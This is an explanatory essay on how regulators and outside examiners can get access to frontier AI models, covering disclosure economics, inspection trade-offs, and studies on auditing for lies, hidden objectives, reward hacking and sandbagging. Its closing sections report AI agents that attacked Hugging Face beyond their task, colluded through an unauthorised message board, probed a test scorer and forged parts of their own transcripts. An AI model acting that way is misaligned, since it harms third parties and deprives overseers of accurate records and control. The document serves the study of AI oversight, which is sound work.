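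A developer may also be silent only because it has not run a test and has no result to hide. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, warn that developers may prefer not to find out about serious problems. They also expect developers to be tempted to misreport what they know, and compare them to the tobacco companies, which concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years.

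### When disclosure is costly

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the argument. Zhu explains in the lecture slides *Verrecchia (1983)* that a manager in this model who reveals what he knows reduces the firm's value by a fixed amount, the proprietary cost. He therefore reveals only news above a threshold, where it is good enough to make up for the cost.

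In the apple example, buyers can no longer assume that an unlabelled box is empty once sellers have to pay for labels. Suppose that every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely, that apples sell for $1 each and that a label costs $10. A seller with 20 apples earns $10 after paying for the label. If everyone with fewer than 20 stays silent, unlabelled boxes hold 10 apples on average and also sell for $10, so only sellers with more than 20 apples gain from labelling. If a label costs $30, that threshold rises to 60 apples, and at $50 no seller gains from labelling.

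Disclosure hurts an AI developer mainly by letting others use what it reveals. The accounting paper *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure lowers the present value of a firm's cash flows, and a training method that rivals have not discovered clearly fits this definition. Askell and colleagues list the chance to benefit from the leader's research as one advantage of entering a market late, and a leader increases that advantage by publishing its methods. A developer with a safe model and a valuable method may therefore disclose as little as a developer with a dangerous model, so a regulator that always treats nondisclosure as evidence of danger will often be wrong.

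Developers also disclose to several audiences at once. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001) notes that disclosure models of this kind typically treat the market as a single, representative consumer of information. But a developer cannot publish a score for only one audience, and a high score at finding flaws in software attracts customers, worries regulators and shows thieves which model is worth stealing.

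A legal duty to disclose reduces the commercial risk of publication because, as Brundage observes in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, no company has to share the required information alone. Competitors under the same law must disclose comparable information. The duty doesn't prevent theft, and foreign laboratories outside the law's reach can read the disclosures without publishing anything in return.

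### Arrow's disclosure paradox

A developer that tried to recover the cost by selling its information would face a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow identified in 1962: a buyer cannot tell what information is worth without seeing it, and after seeing it no longer needs to pay. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of John Harrison, the English clockmaker who worked out how to find longitude at sea. Once he had shown his clock to the officials in charge of the reward for solving the problem, he could no longer threaten to withhold the knowledge, and they made him wait some forty years for full payment.

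Patents and non-disclosure agreements help only after someone has misused the information, and the owner must first notice the misuse and prove it. Misuse is difficult to notice and to prove when a competitor applies a training technique inside its own data centre.

A regulator has much the same problem as Arrow's buyer, although it does not pay for information. It cannot judge whether a document matters without reading it, and its staff cannot forget what they have read. The developer would like the regulator to specify in advance exactly what it needs, but that is hard for an outsider to do.

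Answering only narrow questions is risky for both sides. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift and receives proof that the item for sale can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, but the item is actually an elephant. A regulator that asks only whether a model passed one biology test could be similarly surprised. Meanwhile, the developer may reveal more than it intends, because just knowing that something is possible can be valuable. During the Second World War, the news that the Manhattan Project had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have steered rival programmes away from dead ends, even without technical detail.

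### The transparency-security trade-off

States face the same difficulty when they negotiate limits on weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model one state that could secretly arm and another that wants to prevent it. Inspection must be likely enough to catch cheating to deter the first state, but it must not reveal so much else that the second state would rather exploit what it learns than keep to the agreement. If the inspection needed to deter cheating would reveal too much, the states cannot reach an agreement, even though both would be better off with one.

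A strong temptation to cheat does not by itself rule out an agreement. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors could learn whether a state was cheating and nothing else of military use, some level of inspection short of perfect would always be enough to make an agreement possible.

Their starkest case is Iraq before the 2003 war. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the security office that guarded him. That office also concealed weapons work, so inspectors had good reason to go there. But the United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown and could have used what the inspectors saw. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. They reasoned much as Grossman's buyers do, but in this case disclosure could have led to the fall of Saddam's regime.

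The superpowers did better with the treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then concluded that it could not accept them at its own sites. The final terms were narrower: at a missile factory, for example, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type without revealing technical details of the other missiles made there. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their military objected more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect real secrets. AI regulators can expect both kinds of objection, and they will struggle to tell them apart without knowing something about what the company is protecting.

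Several features of AI make the trade-off severe. Coe and Vaynman expect it to be worst for things that are small, quick to produce, similar to civilian goods and located near other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, note that almost all technology has both civilian and military applications. With AI, the same file can serve both, because the weights that give a model a dangerous ability are also the company's commercial product. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, add that a nuclear inspector can measure enriched uranium, but computations leave no physical traces to show what a chip has been used for. To learn much, an inspector has to look at the secret information itself.

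The comparison with arms control is closest when the regulator and the developer are in rival countries. A domestic regulator is unlikely to build a competing model. It is more likely that someone will steal the weights from the regulator, or that one of its employees will leave for another AI company. Brundage is encouraged by the example of chemical plants, where inspectors routinely check for weapons production and still protect the owners' intellectual property.

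### A worked example

The figures below are invented. The leakage cost is the loss the developer expects from secrets getting out, in arbitrary units.

| Method of inspection | Share of violations detected | Leakage cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the developer's documents | 20% | 1 |
| Testing through an API, by sending inputs and reading outputs | 50% | 3 |
| Inspecting the weights | 90% | 20 |
| Inspecting the weights in a protected setting | 90% | 5 |

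The regulator needs to detect 80 percent of violations, and the developer will accept a cost of up to 10. Without the protected setting, the most revealing inspection the developer will accept is the API test, which detects only 50 percent. Adding the documents raises this to 60 percent, at a total cost of 4, if the two methods miss violations independently of each other. Inspecting the weights is the only method that detects enough violations, but it costs twice what the developer will accept, so the two sides can't reach a deal.

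The protected setting makes a deal possible by cutting the cost of inspecting the weights to 5. This assumes the examiners can work as well inside it as outside. If the setting's restrictions kept them from using some of their tools and detection fell to 75 percent, the regulator would have to refuse the deal.

The government could instead fine developers that refuse inspection, but this would not make the inspection any safer. Suppose the fine made the developer willing to accept an expected loss of 25. The regulator could then inspect the weights without any special protection, but the expected loss from leakage would still be 20. Other people would also bear some of the harm, because a leaked model may give more people a dangerous ability.

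### Disclosure inside secure hardware

Stephenson and colleagues analyse how a protected setting could help an inventor and an investor. Only the inventor knows what the invention is worth. The inventor could develop it alone but would realise only part of its value. The investor will not pay without seeing the invention, but can take whatever the inventor shows without paying for it. Without protection, the inventor therefore shows nothing and the two make no deal.

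In the protected version, the inventor and the investor each delegate the decision to an AI agent. Both agents run inside a secure enclave, a hardware-protected part of a computer designed so that the machine's operator cannot read its contents. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, and they bargain over the price. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either declines, the enclave deletes everything.

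The agents divide the gain from cooperation equally. If the inventor could realise a fraction α of the value alone, the price is (1 + α)/2 of the full value. Suppose an invention is worth $100 million and the inventor could make $40 million alone. The price is then $70 million and the investor keeps $30 million, so each gains $30 million from the deal. Because the price rises with the value shown, the inventor does best by showing everything.

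This result holds only if the secret is worth less than the cost of stealing it. To raise that cost, the inventor can split the secret among enclaves run by different companies, so that several would have to conspire to recover it. In the paper's example, any three of five companies can reconstruct the secret. A conspiracy has about a 4.4 percent chance of being detected, and detection would cost each company involved $7.5 billion. On these assumptions, which Stephenson and colleagues call somewhat ad hoc, the enclaves can protect a secret worth up to about $1 billion.

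The largest AI training runs may soon cost that much, and a hostile state might value a stolen AI model at far more than its training cost. When a secret is worth more than the limit, the inventor in the theoretical model discloses only part of it. Partial disclosure works for an invention that can be divided, but a regulator cannot usefully test two-thirds of an AI model's weights.

The arrangement can still work when the agents make quite large mistakes. The inventor's agent rejects offers that are too low, and a fixed budget limits how much the investor's agent can overpay. When the inventor's share is 60 percent, the investor still expects to profit until the agent's pricing errors reach 60 percent of the value of the best possible invention. Without a budget limit, that threshold falls to 40 percent. A regulator has no comparable limit on its losses if its agent wrongly clears a dangerous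 model.

Regulation is easier than investment in one respect, because the regulator needs only a verdict and the model never has to leave the enclave. But an inventor seeking investment earns more by showing more, whereas a developer facing regulation may benefit from hiding a dangerous ability, for example by submitting a weaker version of its model. Keeping the submitted model secret in an enclave doesn't guarantee that the developer submitted the right one.

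The rule about deletion would also have to change. An investor who turns down an invention can do without it, but a regulator that discovers a dangerous ability has to act, so the result must be released even if the developer objects. A developer that expects a bad result will then refuse to take part unless the law requires it to or refusing counts against it.

If a developer could have its model tested with little risk to its secrets and still refused, a regulator would have much better grounds for suspicion than it does today. In the apple example, cutting the cost of a label from $10 to $2 lowers the threshold from 20 apples to 4, so an unlabelled box is again nearly empty.

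### The case for publishing everything

If developers published their models' weights, code and data, outsiders would not need to negotiate access. Examiners whom a developer would never have invited could study the model, and the developer could not stop them from reporting what they found. Anderljung and colleagues argue that outsiders bring expertise and motives that a company's own staff lack. Users discovered many abilities of earlier models only after release. Other laboratories could try to reproduce DeepSeek's method for R1 only because the company had published it.

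Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access to AI models can reduce safety. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15 percent, so most countries cannot train an advanced model. Downloadable models are one of the few ways they can run AI without depending on a foreign provider. If governments cut off these models without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to unofficial tools, smuggled chips and providers outside Western rules, where regulators would see less of what they do.

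Gomes has good evidence that people evade restrictions. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. But this evidence is only indirectly about open weights. The smuggling case does not show how many chips the controls kept out, and an employee who uses a prohibited chatbot has not gained a capability that was previously unavailable.

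Keeping weights private does not guarantee safety either. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with ten examples and for less than $0.20. But OpenAI can screen customers' training files or shut down the service, while a developer that has published its weights can do neither.

Gomes defends openness, but not unconditionally. The paper recommends building checks into the chips that run the models, and concedes that the weights that give a country independence also let anyone remove the safeguards.

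### Why publication is hard to reverse

A developer cannot recall downloaded weights, so it cannot undo a mistaken decision to publish a model. Anderljung and colleagues warn that a model may appear harmless at release but prove dangerous years later, as users find new ways to extend its capabilities.

Publishing information about a model can also spread its abilities. According to Anderljung and colleagues, knowledge of a model's training methods, size or capabilities can help malicious actors build a similar one. Even records kept for safety can help them. A complete list of the documents that a developer removed from its training data would help an examiner judge the filter, but an attacker could use the same list to choose documents for retraining the model.

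Publishing a model does the most harm when it is stronger than anything people can already download, because release gives up a lead of several months that defenders could have used to fix vulnerable software or prepare other protections. Secrecy probably provides little more than those months, so it is most valuable for the newest abilities, and only if defenders use the time.

For those newest models, Anderljung and colleagues suggest "structured access", which lets outsiders work with a model through a controlled interface without receiving a copy. The developer can still withdraw the model, but this approach gives up much of the benefit of openness. A few approved examiners will not check everything that thousands of people with open access would, and whoever controls the examiners' access can effectively veto their work.

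## How much access an outside examiner needs

A regulator and a developer that agree on structured access still have to settle what the examiner may see and do. Access can range from only querying the finished product to working with the weights, the training data and the company's internal reports. To find a compromise, both sides need to know which questions examiners can answer with each kind of access.

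### The levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what examiners can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. With black-box access to the model, examiners can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, they can also inspect and change its internal workings, including its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input). Grey-box access covers everything in between, such as seeing the probability the model assigned to each word it wrote.

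| Access | Questions it helps to answer | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Does the model help with a dangerous task when a skilled tester asks? | Little that customers cannot see |
| Probabilities | How likely is a dangerous answer, including one the model rarely gives? | The model's size and other design details |
| Internal activations | Does the model have knowledge that its answers conceal? | Sometimes enough to reconstruct parts of the model |
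| Fine-tuning | What could the model do after a little more training? | Datasets and methods that defeat the safeguards |
| Weights | How does the model stand up to the strongest attacks? | The model itself |
| Training data | What could the model have learned, and did the filters work? | Methods of choosing data that rivals could copy |
| Internal documents | Do the developer's own tests support its public claims? | Known weaknesses and hazardous test results |

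Developers can make black-box access much more useful without revealing the model's internals. They can supply a version not trained to refuse, switch off the filters that screen questions and answers, and show the reasoning the model writes before it replies. All three help examiners tell whether a model is refusing to answer or is unable to.

Seeing a model's output probabilities mainly saves testers time. Suppose a model picks the dangerous option in a multiple-choice test once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who reads 100 answers will miss it about nine times out of ten, but the probabilities show it after a single query. Fine-tuning is better for finding the upper limit of what a model can do.

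Internal documents help examiners interpret their own results. OpenAI once told METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, only that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. With the full test reports, an evaluator could also judge whether the company's tests had been too weak to find anything.

The European Union's Code of Practice, a guide to complying with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to define it. The lowest gives examiners black-box access to several versions of the model, basic information and at least 20 working days. The middle level adds probabilities, unrestricted fine-tuning and more detail on the developer's tests, and Charnock and colleagues think companies could provide it today. The highest adds activations, a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal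 reports. In January 2026 they wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on a closed model.

In practice, outside evaluators often got less than even the lowest level of access. Those testing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which is enough to run existing tests but seldom enough to design new ones or repeat those that failed. Anderljung and colleagues had recommended at least six months for the leading models of 2023.

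Charnock and colleagues doubt that a developer can make up for withholding one of the main kinds of access by offering more of another. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input sets off, would be very hard to find from outputs even if the examiner had the whole training dataset. They do accept some substitutions, such as giving examiners output probabilities when time is short so that the examiners need fewer samples.

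### The 2024 argument against black-box audits

The case for deeper access predates these proposals. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) objected to the usual arrangement at the time, in which outside auditors could only query the leading closed models and read a short public description of them. Some companies preferred to limit access. While lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code.

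The main argument for white-box access is that a limited number of queries can prove that a fault exists but not that it doesn't. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare sample answers. White-box access also lets the auditor check whether the user's professed politics can be inferred from the model's activations. If they can't, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers, even on questions the auditor never thought to ask.

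White-box access also helps auditors find inputs that make a model fail, because they can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open-weight models and then trying them on the closed ones. An auditor without access to a closed model's internals can do the same, but an attack that works on an open-weight model may not work on the closed one.

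In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Cen and Alur gave more weight to the advantages of black-box access. It works on any model, carries less risk than deeper access and shows how the system behaves in use. They considered it the minimum for an informative audit but did not settle when auditors need more. Casper and colleagues surveyed earlier research and did not measure how much an auditor gains from each level of access.

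### A grid of access, data and compute

Cen later took up the open question with Goyal and one other colleague. They varied access, data and compute together to see how much each contributes and whether one can replace another. Access ranged from seeing only the model's answer to seeing all its hidden layers, the stages of computation between input and output. Data meant the number of queries or recorded conversations available to the examiner, not the developer's training data. Compute meant the size of the examiner's probe, a small neural network that learns from labelled examples to give a verdict on the model.

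For each combination of the three, the researchers trained a probe with only those resources and tested it on cases it had not seen. They repeated this 64 times with different random draws, then drew curves connecting the combinations that performed equally well. If a curve connects a combination of high access and little data to one of low access and plenty of data, the examiner can make up for less access with more data.

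### Fairness gaps

A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If f(x) is the prediction for a person x, and A is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, the gap is |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|, where E means the average. A model that approves 60 percent of loan applications from one group and 45 percent from the other has a gap of 0.15.

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data. They rewarded a gap in some and penalised it in others so that the gaps varied widely. The probe had to estimate each model's gap from 4 to 100 queries. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, but deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

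Access beyond black-box matters little here because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, which an examiner with black-box access already has. The examiner mostly needs enough outputs to calculate reliable averages.

Other questions about bias may need more access. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a way to audit language models by manipulating their internal workings. A steering vector is a set of numbers that an examiner adds to a model's activations to push it towards a concept. This method often found substantial bias where input-output tests showed little. The two results are compatible if steering measures how strongly a decision depends on a concept, since that dependence may not affect the average answer to the examiner's chosen questions.

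### Falsified answers

A developer that runs an examiner's queries could cheat by giving the model a different input and presenting the result as the answer to the examiner's query. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. For each query, they picked a similar input that produced the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen falsified answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

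Probes given only the model's yes-or-no answer scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Access to the raw score behind the answer added 0.08 on average. The last hidden layer added another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retains details of the input that later layers lose. Using more than about 100 queries per model made little difference.

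Together these gains bring the average to only about 0.69, although that average includes the smallest probes and those with a single query per model. An examiner's success also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. When the researchers picked the nearest input with the opposite answer and did not match the model's confidence, the raw score alone gave near-perfect detection.

Cen and Alur saw an advantage in black-box audits because their results reflect how the system behaves in practice. That is true only if the developer runs the right model on the right input. An examiner who can run the weights directly doesn't have to worry about substituted inputs, but still has to establish that the developer actually uses those weights.

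### Lies told by language models

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models, Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They took the conversations from Liars' Bench, a collection of replies labelled as honest or lies. In each conversation, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city. Before the question, the model receives a separate instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

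| Access | AUROC with 100 transcripts | AUROC with 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The lowest figure is derived from the reported gain of about 0.17 when examiners without access to hidden layers went from 100 to 3,000 transcripts. Even with 30 times as much data, they did slightly worse than examiners who could see one hidden layer. Seeing more than one layer helped little. The hidden layer closest to the output added 0.13 on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

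The benefit of full access differed considerably between models. Using only the text of the replies, the probes scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma. Mistral was also the only model for which more data could make up for the missing hidden layers. A rule that set the required access by testing one model could therefore be too strict or too lax for another.

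The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new settings, the model misdescribes its own character. The other two are closer to what a regulator concerned about weapons would want to catch. In both, a user states a harmful purpose and asks a question about biology, chemistry or computer security that could help with an attack. The model then either denies knowing an answer it gives under neutral conditions or deliberately picks a different one.

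When the model picked a different answer, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing, with scores of 0.49 and 0.47. In this setting, detection was best when the probe was given probabilities and slightly worse when it was given hidden layers. Training on more than about 560 transcripts also tended to make the probes worse at detecting unfamiliar lies.

The probes may have partly learned to recognise an instruction to deceive instead of deception itself. The activations came from replaying each conversation with the instruction included, so the instruction could have left traces in the hidden layers even though the probes were never given its text. A detector like this could score 0.98 in an examiner's trial and then miss a model hiding what it knows about pathogens.

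### How far the grid results apply

The classifiers in the first two tasks have 865 parameters each, and the largest probes have about 200,000. The examiner's tool could thus be about 230 times larger than the model it examined, an advantage nobody will have over a leading language model. The lie-detection task used real language models, but they were open-weight and most of the lies were scripted. None of the three tasks measures a dangerous capability, since catching a model in a lie about a pathogen would not show how much it could help someone make a weapon.

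Better tools might also achieve more with the same access, so each score is a minimum for what that combination allows. Outsiders can't use the method to work out how much access they need to a particular closed model, because it requires already having every level of access and knowing the right answers. A developer or a government laboratory with full access could run it.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that the three resources can sometimes replace one another, and that rules should specify all three together, not just access. The case for specifying all three is well supported, since an examiner with plenty of access but too few queries would estimate a fairness gap badly. The evidence that data can replace access is weaker. Data could replace access for lies told by Mistral, but not on average across the four models, and no amount of data helped probes that had only yes-or-no answers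 to detect falsification. These results fit Charnock and colleagues' doubts about replacing one kind of access with another.

### The search for hidden objectives

Examiners in these experiments knew what they were looking for. In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested a harder case with an auditing game. They trained a language model to pursue high training scores in ways its designers did not intend (a fault called reward hacking) and to conceal that objective. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model.

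*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team that could use the weights and the training data uncovered the objective, while the team limited to an API did not. This supports Casper and colleagues' argument, but only one team lacked deeper access, so the difference could partly reflect the teams' skill. The game also cannot show how much the weights and the data each helped a team that had both.

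Some of the techniques from the game don't require access to the model's internals. In one, the auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to hide something when answering as an assistant may reveal it when writing as someone else. In another, the auditor removes the conversation format and has the model continue plain text. An ordinary chat window allows neither, so even black-box examiners may need a special interface.

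Sheshadri and colleagues tested such techniques on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of Llama, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two ways of teaching each behaviour and combined each with two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model with various sets of tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent counted as successful if any guess was right.

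With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 52 and 58 percent. They used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, which the agent rarely did well on its own. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 percent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points on models that had received the tougher training against confessing.

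One of the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped the agent discover this. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

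The white-box tools often produced relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. For example, a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into recognisable concepts, flagged the format of competitive programming problems in a model that faked solutions to impossible coding tasks. The agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A human expert or a more capable agent might have used this evidence. The experiment shows how much this agent gained from these tools, but white-box access may offer more.

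Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in how much access outsiders get. But the team has released the models and the agent, so others can check the result or try better tools.

In 2025, Taylor and colleagues ran another game with models that sandbagged, meaning that they deliberately underperformed in tests of their abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access, which lets an examiner see only a model's outputs, was not enough to identify those models. This game bears more directly on proliferation than a search for flattery does, because a sandbagging model could appear to lack weapons knowledge that it has.

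Fine-tuning may offer another way to expose hidden behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) demonstrates a method that can identify a behaviour even when the auditor does not know what triggers it. But the auditor needs examples of the unwanted behaviour and must prepare a separate dataset for each behaviour they suspect. The paper presents the method as a proof of concept and does not establish how often it misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

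### Choosing access for each decision

A regulator judging whether a model is dangerous can start with its outputs, provided that the developer supplies a version that doesn't refuse requests. If the model performs the dangerous task well, the regulator needs no deeper access to establish that it's capable of it. A poor performance is harder to interpret, because the model may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) or the testers may have prompted it poorly. In that case, letting the regulator fine-tune the model and examine its activations is worth the security risk.

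If the developer plans to publish the weights, examiners need to be able to fine-tune the model from the start, and they need details of what the developer filtered out of the training data. Access to the model is much less useful for investigating theft or distillation, or for detecting a new training run, because most of the evidence is outside the model.

Even examiners who need to fine-tune a model or inspect its activations do not necessarily need a copy of its weights. Casper and colleagues argue that structured access can allow both. The developer would have to design the interface carefully, because an examiner could reconstruct the weights from some intermediate results. It would also need a way to settle disputes over tests that it considers too revealing but the examiner considers essential.

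## Evaluators working inside the company

A developer that will not send its model or records to an outside examiner can let the examiner work on its premises or systems instead. Such an examiner is called an embedded evaluator. The arrangement is a trusted shared environment that relies on people and contracts, so it needs no new technology.

Inspections of this kind usually follow the same steps. The company and the examiner agree to work together, then decide what the examiner must keep secret and which questions the inspection will address. The examiner works on site, often under supervision, and writes a draft. The company removes its secrets from the draft, and the examiner publishes the rest.

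### Clean teams in mergers

Companies that plan to merge face a similar problem. Each wants to see the other's prices, costs and customer contracts before committing. But competition law restricts such exchanges, and if the deal falls through, the companies will be competitors who know each other's secrets. They therefore appoint a clean team, usually outside lawyers and consultants. The team reads both firms' confidential files and passes on only conclusions that the lawyers have cleared, such as the total saving from combining two supply chains.

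In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that companies routinely show sensitive information to potential acquirers, financial auditors and security testers under controlled terms, and argue that AI developers could do the same. The comparison with mergers works well for keeping information confidential, but less well for giving outsiders reason to trust the findings. A buyer helps choose the "clean team" that reviews the other firm's sensitive files, and after the merger it owns those files and can check the team's conclusions. The public has no say in who examines an AI developer and may never see the evidence.

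### The terms of the Hugging Face inquiry

OpenAI accepted such an inspection after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in detail. Two METR employees and a third researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work at its offices that evening. They had planned to stay two days but worked there for six, over three visits.

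The agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions they had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test they were taking had contributed to their behaviour

The first six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the last one.

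The researchers had no mandate to ask how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies worked, or how extensive the security breach was. A regulator worried about proliferation would probably have started with the extent of the breach, because it bears on whether anyone could have copied a model. The investigation covered events up to 13 July, but OpenAI has said that the agents went on to compromise its own infrastructure after that date.

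### Access on site

About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model, which the investigators could not query. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the agents had done but could not rerun the model under different conditions to find out why.

The evaluators also could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for data and rely on staff to collect it. They did speak in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. On the first visit they received about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and later they received about 200 more. OpenAI also gave them 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission, but the full set arrived late on the last day.

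An examiner who sees only what a company has selected needs to know how much is missing. To estimate this, METR's investigators took a random sample of 100 messages from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found the agents for only three messages. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of agent activity.

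OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them a much larger set, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. By the same test, the agents in the new set had written well over 95 percent of the messages. Some transcripts were incomplete, so METR estimated that it had a little over 90 percent of the relevant activity.

Other inspectors could reuse this check wherever two records describe the same events. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check would be weaker against a company that set out to deceive. Such a company would still have to alter both records consistently to hide an agent's work.

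Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. The analysis agents overlooked data, invented differences between datasets and often sided with the agents they were reviewing. METR noticed no deliberate lies, but was not confident that it would have detected them.

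### Drafting and redaction

The investigators wrote part of their first draft at OpenAI's offices, and the company sent it to their outside accounts the next morning. OpenAI commented on several drafts, and in response the investigators corrected errors and revised the drafts for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

METR had the right to describe the general scope and terms of the inquiry, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. To limit the harm from such redactions, the report opens with a statement on whether OpenAI removed anything important that the two sides could not agree how to describe. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions.

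Outsiders know about some of the redactions in METR's report. The private version contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. That context may be a valuable trade secret, but it may also help explain why the agents behaved as they did.

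A redaction statement cannot show where an investigator chose softer wording. METR acknowledged that it worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this concern influenced its judgement in drafting and editing, though it stood by its findings. The admission makes the report more credible, but it also shows that an examiner can feel pressure without any instruction from the company.

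### What the inquiry established

Hugging Face could investigate the attack on its own servers, but OpenAI held the agents' reasoning and the main record of their messages. METR used these records to establish that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this very rarely stopped them.

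The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. In July, The Decoder reported OpenAI's explanation that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions, but METR later concluded that most of them were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

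The evidence for that conclusion is suggestive but not strong. METR had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest. The system identified the scorer as the main motive in about 60 cases and solutions or other agents' records in about 30. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and they thought the two motives often overlapped.

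The most important finding for future inspections is that in at least 96 of the transcripts, an agent had forged part of the record by appearing to run one command while it ran another or returned a false result. METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique. But transcripts are among the best evidence an embedded evaluator can get, and a more capable agent might falsify them well enough to mislead both the evaluator and the company.

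OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the outside assessment informed the company's analysis. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and the agreed scope did not include checking its claims. METR's participation therefore does not imply that it endorses everything OpenAI wrote about the incident.

### Who controls publication

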